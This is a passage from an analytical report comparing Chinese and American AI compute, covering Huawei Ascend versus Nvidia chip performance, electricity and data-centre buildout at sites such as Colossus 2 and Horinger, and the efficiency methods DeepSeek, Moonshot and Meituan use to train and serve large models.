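H100e counts only arithmetic, so it may underrate Huawei, whose engineers can design whole systems that make weaker chips work well together. ChinaTalk gives the example of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, but its memory is so fast that it may serve users better than an H100 does.

The evidence supports this argument best for inference. Suppose writing one token requires reading 20 gigabytes from memory. A chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can write at most 200 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is, and one that reads 8 terabytes per second can write at most 400. Real systems serve many users at once and share some of that reading among them, but memory speed still matters a great deal.

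In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. The chip analyst Ryan Cunningham checked that ratio in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory and memory speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and about five times the raw compute. Inference depends on both memory and compute, and Cunningham's model estimated the GB300's inference performance at 2.9 to 3.3 times the Ascend's.

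Cunningham also cites a public test in which a rack of 72 GB300s processed 79 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 4,000 of the chips would process about 4.4 trillion a day. The model gives 3.1 to 4.8 trillion for 16,000 Ascends running a comparable workload, although this range is calculated rather than measured.

Nvidia's lead is much wider in training, which depends more on arithmetic and requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly. Large Ascend clusters have sustained about 30% of their rated speed. If an Nvidia cluster sustains 50%, near the top of the range for recent large runs, a fivefold gap in rated speed becomes a more than eightfold gap in sustained speed. Failures and restarts widen the gap further, and Cunningham estimates that it takes 8 to 10 Ascends to match one GB300.

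| Comparison | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Raw compute and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training frontier models | 8 to 10 |

In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips and said the system was already carrying substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that during a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second. These speeds are less impressive than the average input of about 98,000 tokens suggests, because 97.2% of that input was already stored from earlier requests, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for the average request. Nvidia's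 chips would benefit from the same storage, so the results show that Ascends can run a commercial service, but not how many Nvidia chips would do the same work.

Huawei also links more chips into a single fast network than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, and its planned SuperPoD would connect 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. A large group suits mixture-of-experts models because each chip can hold fewer of the model's parts. But Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once, while messages between distant chips in a SuperPoD pass through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this affects performance.

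Linking chips can at most raise the share of their rated speed that they sustain. Even a rise from 30% to an impossible 100% would be a 3.3-fold gain, far less than the 25-fold gap in output. McGuire estimated that even under aggressive assumptions Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, versus almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems.

Software could matter as much as any of this. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another. Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027, but Epoch AI considers that software years behind Nvidia's. Better software would make Huawei more competitive on each job, but DeepSeek's code also supports Nvidia's chips, so some of the gains would help both sides.

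Measured in H100e, Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which somewhat understates its share for inference and somewhat overstates it for training. If four Huawei chips matched one of Nvidia's in inference, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal 375,000 Nvidia chips, or about 6% of the 5.9 million that Nvidia is making. The 6% figure favors Huawei, because half of its chips are the 950PR, which has slower memory, and some of Nvidia's are the newer Rubin. At the training ratio of nine to one, the share is just under 3%.

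## Electricity and data centres: who can build faster

Huang argues that electricity can make up for the shortage of good Chinese chips. A country with plenty of electricity can run more chips, even if each one wastes power. China has the electricity, but that helps only if power limits how many chips it can run.

### Power plants added each year

China's generating capacity reached 3,890 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, up 16.1% in a year, according to government statistics in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of about 540 GW. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. American developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

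This tenfold gap overstates how much electricity China gained, because 434 GW of its new capacity was solar and wind. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47% of China's capacity but 22% of its output. A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore generates about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of China's other capacity. On that basis, China's additions would generate about as much as 250 GW of its other plants. Demand for some of the new capacity may also have been weak, since CGTN (2026) reports that the average Chinese power plant ran for 3,119 hours in 2025, 312 fewer than the year before.

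The American total should be discounted more heavily, because about 27 GW of it was solar and 15 GW was batteries, which store electricity but generate none. China's thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew 6% to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). That increase is about 85 GW of plants that can run day and night, more than all the capacity the United States added.

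American developers plan to add 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, of which 43 GW is solar, 24 GW batteries, 12 GW wind and only 6 GW natural gas. Some of this will probably be delayed. In EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), a mid-2025 survey, developers expected to add 64 GW that year, 11 GW more than they added.

AI still uses only a small share of this power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*, the consultancy Rystad Energy expects the capacity of Chinese data centres of every kind to nearly double to 60 GW by 2030, when they would use 2.3% of the country's electricity. China added more than 60 GW of thermal capacity in 2025.

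### Waiting for a connection

The United States has enough electricity for its data centres today but struggles to deliver it to them. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* describes connecting new sites to the grid as the main constraint. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with the analyst Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, puts AI labs' connection requests at roughly 1,000 GW. That is more than 30 times the world's AI capacity, so developers can't seriously intend to build most of it, but the long queue still delays the real projects.

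Developers get around the queue by generating their own power. The best-known example is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates that the site has about 1.3 GW of its own generation, mostly gas turbines and batteries. Only the older Colossus 1 draws on the grid. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) notes that xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

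Local politics could make this harder. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects the November elections to push developers towards worse locations and longer waits for electricity, which would raise the cost of AI. An Atlantic Council analysis, which EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Leadership Hinges on Grid Expansion as Power Costs Rise* (2026) summarised in December, called for rapidly expanding power supplies and transmission lines. Epoch AI's researchers argued a year earlier that power is less of a bottleneck for the US than most people think.

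So far, the pace of building supports Epoch AI's view. The world's largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and more than a million by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the computing record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The power record has doubled every ten months, more slowly because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's list of planned sites shows Meta's Hyperion reaching about 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. If nothing larger comes first, the computing record will double about every ten months until then, a slowdown that would not yet be a sign of a power shortage.

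### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite photographs. AI servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and type of cooling units on a building indicate how much computing equipment it can hold. The estimate leaves out one of the campus's three zones, which has almost no cooling towers. The other two have four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of *IT power*, the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. In some images, coloured ghosts around the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning.

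Racks in the area are only about 76% full, according to local reports, which lowers the power estimate to about 217 MW. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, using about 170 MW. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were available when each building opened. They estimate that Horinger runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

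| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | February 2025 | October 2023 |
| First computing in operation | October 2025, after 8 months | June 2025, after 20 months |
| IT power, August 2026 | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Compute, August 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e |
| Estimated capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Projected IT power when the current buildout ends | 1,531 MW in early 2027 | 351 MW in early 2028 |

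Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute, or 5.5% using Epoch AI's newer figures, which list Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW. The largest American site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, so Horinger was two years behind in August 2026.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye think that two others, one run by VNET and one by Huawei at Wuhu, match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's list of record sites gives Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, which would make it larger than all three. That is still only about an eighth of Colossus 2's size in August.

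The comparison of building times is less fair to China than it looks, because Colossus 2 began with an existing building, while Huawei started on land where villages had stood. SpaceXAI is also unusually fast even for the United States. SemiAnalysis reported that the company built Colossus 1 in 122 days (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2*). But Epoch AI has found that other American developers can also build gigawatt sites in two years or less, and Huawei has taken about two years for each 40 to 80 MW building.

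Construction may not have been the slow part at Horinger. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from a few cooling towers, but didn't start running until May 2026, 15 months later. For American sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing the roof and switching on. A chip shortage would explain the wait, and so would late cooling equipment, since a crane still stood over the building in March 2026. The photographs don't show which was the cause.

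### Compute per megawatt

At Horinger, 81,000 H100e on 170 MW comes to about 476 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175, or 2.5 times as much. To match Colossus 2's August capacity with Horinger's mix of chips, Huawei would need

1,112,000 / 476 ≈ 2,340 MW,

or about 2.3 GW of IT power, where SpaceXAI used 0.95 GW. Matching the newer figure for Colossus 2 would take about 3.1 GW.

China could easily power a site with 2.3 GW of IT equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the IT power, so the site might need up to 3.5 GW from the grid, about 4% of the thermal capacity that China added in 2025. The extra electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, running an additional 1.4 GW all year would cost about $700 million, or 2% of what Colossus 2 cost to build.

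Supplying the chips would be much harder. A site of that size would need about 1.46 million Ascend 910Cs, and by Epoch AI's count Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The Memphis site has more compute, measured in H100e, than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Huawei has made the most use of this trade-off. Its CloudMatrix system draws nearly 600 kilowatts, about four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and performs nearly twice the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that this design makes sense in a country where power is not a constraint, and notes that since 2011 China has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has.

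Cunningham estimates that Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and about a third as much as the older 910C. If that is right, Chinese labs need almost no extra energy to serve users with Huawei's latest chips instead of the GB300.

Epoch AI's figures for Horinger suggest that Huawei's chips use more energy per token than Cunningham estimates. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a building due in early 2028 will have about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs drawing 135 MW, or 1.8 kilowatts each. SpaceXAI's filings give 220 MW for 110,000 GB300s, or 2 kilowatts each. In Cunningham's own model, a GB300 produces about three times as many tokens as a 950DT, so if the two chips draw similar power, the Huawei chip uses between two and a half and three times as much energy per token. For Cunningham's estimate to hold, a 950DT and its share of the server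 would have to draw only about 0.65 kilowatts. Measuring power draw in working systems would settle the disagreement.

One GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Huawei 950DTs. Training on the 950DT therefore takes about three times the energy if the chip draws a third as much power as a GB300, and seven to nine times if it draws 1.8 kilowatts.

### What each side spends

The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that export controls had made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these estimates imply that Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much compute, which is close to the sevenfold gap in total compute that Epoch AI estimates from trade records.

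American investment in single sites grew fast in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, the value of the equipment and buildings in operation at Colossus 2 rose from $9.1 billion in January to $35.8 billion in June, and at Horinger it rose from $1.6 billion in March to $6.4 billion in August. OpenAI's Stargate programme is a $500 billion plan for more than 9 GW by 2029, of which 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

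ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data centre costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding computing hardware. Epoch AI's site costs can't show whether China builds more cheaply. They work out at about $38 million per megawatt for both sites, presumably because Epoch AI applied the same rate to each.

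The hardware costs much more than the building. At $38 million per megawatt, a complete 400 MW site costs about $15 billion, of which about $11 billion goes on everything other than construction. ChinaTalk puts the price of Huawei's CloudMatrix at $8 million and Nvidia's rack at $2.6 million. At those prices, the same computing power costs at least 1.5 times as much from Huawei, which would add about $5.5 billion to the site, more than three times what China saves on construction.

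### When electricity could become the limit

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes the need for energy as "downstream" of the need for chips, because power is useful to an AI lab only once it has chips to run. It forecasts that the United States will find enough power through 2027 and 2028. Blablová and Rahman do not list energy among China's main bottlenecks, which they identify as chip manufacturing and software. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China ahead in energy but the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

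Recent Chinese projects fit this argument. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has reportedly finished a 1 GW data centre for Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). At Horinger's ratio, filling a gigawatt would take 476,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger.

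In a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's scenario gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. The forecaster's reasoning was that by then China might have mastered the most advanced lithography machines, while American companies would be running into power limits that China won't face. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) share some of this worry and write that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure.

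In an older forecast, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW, much of it unsuitable for them. The 30 GW figure looks too low now that the United States has added 53 GW in a single year, but most of that was solar and batteries, and IFP considers solar mostly unsuitable for data centres that run around the clock.

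Newer figures still suggest that American electricity supply will be tight by the end of the decade. AI uses a few percent of American electricity, and Epoch AI finds that data-centre power needs have been doubling every year. If AI's share were 3% in 2026, four more doublings would bring its use by 2030 to nearly half of all the electricity the country uses today. To sustain that growth, the country would have to build far more power plants than it plans to.

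Chip production leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. Colossus 2 runs 1,175 H100e per megawatt, and two more years of efficiency gains at 40% a year would raise that to about 2,300. Running the chips produced in 2028 would then take about 43 GW of IT power. If 72% of them stayed in the United States, as in recent years, American data centres would need 37 to 47 GW of new supply in one year, including cooling. In 2025 the United States added 53 GW of capacity in total, including batteries.

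A power shortage would slow American growth, but it would not by itself put China ahead. If American developers could power only 20 GW of new AI equipment in 2030, they would still add 90 million H100e that year, because four years of 40% gains would have raised compute per megawatt to about 4,500 H100e. On the optimistic calculation for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million. China could easily power those chips, which would need 25 to 38 GW even at Horinger's poor ratio. The American lead would shrink to between five and eight times, and China would need far more chip production, or much more efficient chips, to close the remaining gap.

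### Signs that the limit has moved

Idle chips would be the clearest sign that electricity had become the limit on American computing power. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei chips go into use about four months after they are sold. If American companies began holding Nvidia chips for a year or more because they lacked the power to run them, buying more chips would no longer give them more compute. Buyers would also start choosing chips by how much work they do per watt, even at a higher price.

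Delays at planned sites would be visible in satellite images, which will show whether turbines and cooling equipment arrive on time. Epoch AI projects that a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will reach about 3.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2027, less than two months before Hyperion reaches its full size. A delay would be evidence of a power limit only if the buildings and chips were ready first, since a shortage of money or chips would also hold up these sites.

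Racks at Horinger in China are now about three quarters full. Epoch AI expects one more building to open there in December 2026 and no other until early 2028. If Chinese companies filled new gigawatt sites within a few months of finishing them, and Huawei's output rose well above its present 4% of Nvidia's, chips would no longer hold China back and its surplus of electricity would start to matter.

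## What labs short of chips have built: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan

China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, so its leading labs have to get more out of each chip. Three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meituan, have published enough to show how they do it. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, work mainly on AI, while Meituan is a food-delivery company that also trains large models. All three let anyone download their models, and DeepSeek describes its methods in particular detail.

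### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became famous for the low cost of training V3, which it released in December 2024. It reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, added only about $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at the same rent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Stanford's AI Index estimated that the training compute cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

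Most of the thirtyfold cost gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 comes from V3 needing less computation. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so V3's run took about an eleventh of the FLOP. The remaining factor of nearly three comes from differences in how much computation each chip did per hour and the hourly price the estimators used.

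DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and trial runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 12% to 23% of research compute spending at Zhipu and MiniMax. If V3's share was similar, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost $25 million to $45 million. The $5.6 million is also based on renting the chips by the hour, but DeepSeek needed 2,048 H800s before it could start. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would cost about $61 million. A lab that already knew how to train V3 and could rent the chips might repeat the run for $5.6 million, but developing the model cost more.

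### Training runs of about 10^25 FLOP

The newer models are much bigger, and their developers no longer publish what training cost. Their training compute can still be estimated as about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Reading a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, which makes six in all. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that are active for a given token.

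Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card gives both numbers. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

If every parameter had been active, training on the same text would have taken 6 × (1.6 × 10^12) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 33 times as much.

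DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the number of parameters and training tokens for each. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the same figures for Moonshot's 2025 model. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 but has not disclosed how much text it used to train the model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
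|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | undisclosed | 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 |

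The top of the range for K3 applies if Moonshot used as many tokens as Meituan, and the bottom applies if it used no more than it had for K2. Ryan Cunningham, who also assumed 35 trillion tokens, reports 2.4 × 10^25. The rule covers only pre-training and ignores attention and the work of sending tokens to the right experts, so the estimates are accurate to within about a factor of two at best. They also don't account for any computing a lab saves by training on the outputs of stronger models.

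GPT-4's training passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Three years later V4-Pro and LongCat took about the same amount, and K3 perhaps twice as much.

Moonshot relied on extra compute at least as much as on efficiency. K3 took 3 to 7 times as much compute as K2, which came out a year earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) credits the new design, data and training recipe with making scaling about 2.5 times as efficient. Together, the extra compute and the efficiency gain multiplied effective compute by 8 to 18 in a year, a range that includes the 12-fold growth in the illustration of a steady lag.

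DeepSeek's two V4 models give some idea of what extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. Training V4-Pro took about four times as much compute as training V4-Flash, on nearly the same amount of text. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored only slightly higher on school-level mathematics (92.6% against 90.8%), but it answered 55% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 30% for V4-Flash. Knowledge of obscure facts seems to need a large model. DeepSeek also found that V4-Flash could get close to V4-Pro on reasoning problems when it reasoned for longer. This replaces training compute with inference compute, which is also scarce in China.

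V4-Flash is good evidence of efficiency. Its pre-trained version took about a quarter less compute than V3, but it beat the pre-trained version of V3.2, a later model of the same size as V3, on 17 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek reported from its own evaluation.

### What mixture of experts saves

The 33-fold ratio for LongCat overstates how much compute mixture of experts saves, because an ordinary model with 1.6 trillion parameters, all active, would be better than LongCat. The fair comparison is with an ordinary model that performs equally well. On that basis, the Ant Group experiments suggest a saving of about sevenfold for a run of 10^22 FLOP. Their fitted formula implies about 14-fold at 10^25 FLOP, though that is far larger than any run in the experiments.

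Each expert is a small block of parameters, and a routing step chooses a few of them for each token. V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer and uses six. K3 has 896 and uses 16. Meituan goes further by using less computation on easy text, so LongCat's active parameters range from 33 billion to 56 billion depending on the input. Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat* explains how an earlier model did this by including some experts that perform no computation, so that a token sent to them requires almost none.

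LongCat also replaces some arithmetic with memory lookups. It stores 135 billion parameters in a table of common token sequences, and looking up an entry takes far fewer operations than calculating one.

The drawback is that the chips have to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory and spend much of their time passing tokens to each other. Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek's runs suffered sudden jumps in loss, which its engineers traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only until the jumps came back. The engineers got better results by choosing each token's experts in advance, using a slightly older version of the parameters. This slows training by about 20%, so the system switches it on only after a jump and turns it off later.

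Any richer lab can use mixture of experts. Google researchers published an influential version in 2021, well before DeepSeek became known for the design. A leading lab with ten times the compute would gain slightly more from it than DeepSeek does, because the saving grows with the size of the training run.

### Reading long texts cheaply

A Transformer stores data about every token it has processed in a *KV cache*, and uses all of it to generate the next token. For a text of a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons, so long documents and long agent sessions take a lot of computation.

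V4 uses two shortcuts in alternating layers. In *compressed sparse attention*, the model merges the notes on every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million-token text. A quick, low-precision search picks the 1,024 most relevant entries, and V4-Pro reads only those. In *heavily compressed attention*, the model merges the notes on every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and reads them all. Both kinds of layer also read the notes on the last 128 tokens unmerged, since recent words usually matter most.

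DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% as many FLOP per generated token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, although it has a third more active parameters. V4-Flash uses 10% as many FLOP and 7% as much cache as V3.2. The smaller cache should help most on Huawei's chips, whose memory is slower than Nvidia's. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), who tested V4 at SemiAnalysis, write that DeepSeek designed the model partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips.

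DeepSeek published the method and released working code, so a richer lab can adopt it within months. That lab would probably save more in total than DeepSeek, since it has more users. The saving does little for a lab's position at the frontier unless the lab uses the freed chips for research or for models that run longer reasoning.

Chinese labs have been the quickest to use each other's work. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer that Moonshot had adapted for large language models. A quarter of the attention layers in Moonshot's K3 use a variant of a design that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Meituan started from DeepSeek's sparse attention and changed the search so that the chip reads neighbouring entries in memory together, which is faster than jumping between scattered ones. Meituan also runs the search only once for every two layers. Sharing lets several labs with few chips divide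 the experiments among them. American labs can read the same papers but publish much less in return, so here the exchange favours the labs that are behind.

### Fewer bits for each number

A number stored in 8 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 16, and chips can usually multiply it about twice as fast. Using fewer bits increases rounding error, so labs train their models to tolerate it. DeepSeek stores most of V4's cache in 8 bits, which nearly halves the cache's size, and stores the parameters of V4's experts in 4 bits. Moonshot trains K3 with 4-bit parameters from the fine-tuning stage onwards. At that precision, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires at least ten chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each.

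Going from 8 bits to 4 saves memory but doesn't yet save much computation. DeepSeek notes that existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, and estimates that future hardware could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

Low-precision number formats have so far helped owners of Nvidia chips more than owners of Huawei's. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit floating-point format that Nvidia's chips handle directly. Huawei's 910C does not, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip. The newer Ascend 950 supports the floating-point format.

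### Hiding the traffic between chips

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts chosen for a token are often on other chips. A chip sends the token's data there, waits for the calculation and then receives the result. If it does these steps one after another, its arithmetic units sit idle while the data travels.

DeepSeek's engineers split the experts into small groups and work on several groups at once. While a chip calculates for one group, it receives data for the next and sends out results from the previous one. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as well-tuned software that did not overlap the steps. For small, urgent jobs, such as generating practice answers in reinforcement learning, the speedup reached 1.96 times.

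The engineers also worked out how fast the links need to be. The traffic adds no delay as long as

C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

where C is the chip's arithmetic speed, B is the speed of its links, V_comp is the number of operations in the job and V_comm is the number of bytes the chip has to move. For V4-Pro the right-hand side is 6,144 FLOP per byte. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second therefore needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second for this traffic, and anything faster brings little benefit. DeepSeek advises chip designers to aim for that balance and spend the remaining silicon on something else.

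This could have been an advantage for labs with weak chips, but DeepSeek released code for it that runs on Nvidia's chips.

### Pre-training on Chinese chips

Reports about "training on Huawei" often don't distinguish between the stages of training, which place very different demands on the hardware. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's most in pre-training. Reinforcement learning is much closer to inference, because it mostly consists of running copies of a model to generate answers. Fine-tuning lies in between, because it takes less compute than pre-training but still requires the chips to synchronise at every step.

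LongCat is the best evidence that Chinese labs can pre-train a large model without Nvidia chips. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that Meituan used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan itself refers only to "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of linked AI chips, and "alternative hardware platforms". eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0* notes that the company's engineering post never uses the word "domestic" or names a chip vendor.

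Meituan's accelerators have less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concluded that they were probably Huawei's older 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or something similar, and ruled out the 910C because it has 128. But the 910C contains two processors, and engineers who trained models on it describe it as two devices with 64 gigabytes each. If Meituan counts the same way, its 50,000 accelerators could be about 25,000 910Cs.

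Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, assuming that the chips sustained 30% of their rated speed while training and lost some time to failures. That fits Meituan's statement that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". By Cunningham's estimate, each accelerator did about 6 × 10^18 FLOP a day. The H800s that trained V3 each did nearly five times as much, about 28 × 10^18. Meituan says that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy during the run, and that tuning the system raised throughput by more than 35%. LongCat trails the leading models. Meituan has not published how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked.

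It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train the model. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, and Huawei did not specify which stage. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve their Nvidia chips for the most important runs. Moonshot's announcement of K3 does not name the training hardware, but its footnotes mention testing the model on H20s, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. The company had to recalibrate the speed targets in one benchmark for those chips.

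Replacing Nvidia's chips completely would make training much slower. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a K3-sized pre-training run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five.

### Post-training V4 on Huawei's 910C

In July 2026 a group that included Huawei showed that 910Cs can post-train V4. Tom's Hardware reports that the group used at least 1,000 of the chips and also included the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions. The group's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes further training V4-Pro on specialist text and fine-tuning it on worked examples, with all 1.6 trillion parameters trainable. The training focused on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, and raised the model's average score on four tests in that field from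 70% to 77%.

The more important result is that Huawei's chips initially achieved only 11.67% of their rated speed with publicly available software. The engineers raised the figure to 34.22%, getting 2.9 times as much work from the same chips. A lab might judge the hardware very differently after months of tuning by specialists.

Their measurements explain the slow start. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. V4's sparse attention, which saves many FLOP in theory, took about a quarter of the remaining time. The slowest part of the attention computation used the chip's arithmetic units for less than 10% of its running time and spent most of the rest moving data and working out which entries to fetch. One training step launched more than 200,000 small programs, and more than half of them finished in under 20 microseconds.

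The engineers divided the model among chips differently to reduce the most time-consuming kind of communication. They moved some training data to ordinary server memory and fetched each piece while the chips worked on the previous one. They also combined many small programs into larger ones and used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest ones. They chose not to use a DeepSeek scheduling method that overlaps expert traffic with calculation, partly because that traffic took less than 8% of total time on Huawei's system and partly because the method needed more memory than the chips had.

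In the illustration of a tenfold compute gap, a threefold saving that the leader can't use would cut a steady 11-month lag to about six months. The 2.9-fold gain from software written for Ascend chips mostly recovers performance that Nvidia's customers already have, since recent large Nvidia runs reached 38% to 55% of rated speed. So although that software is no use on Nvidia's chips, it makes the stock of Huawei chips more useful without putting their owners ahead.

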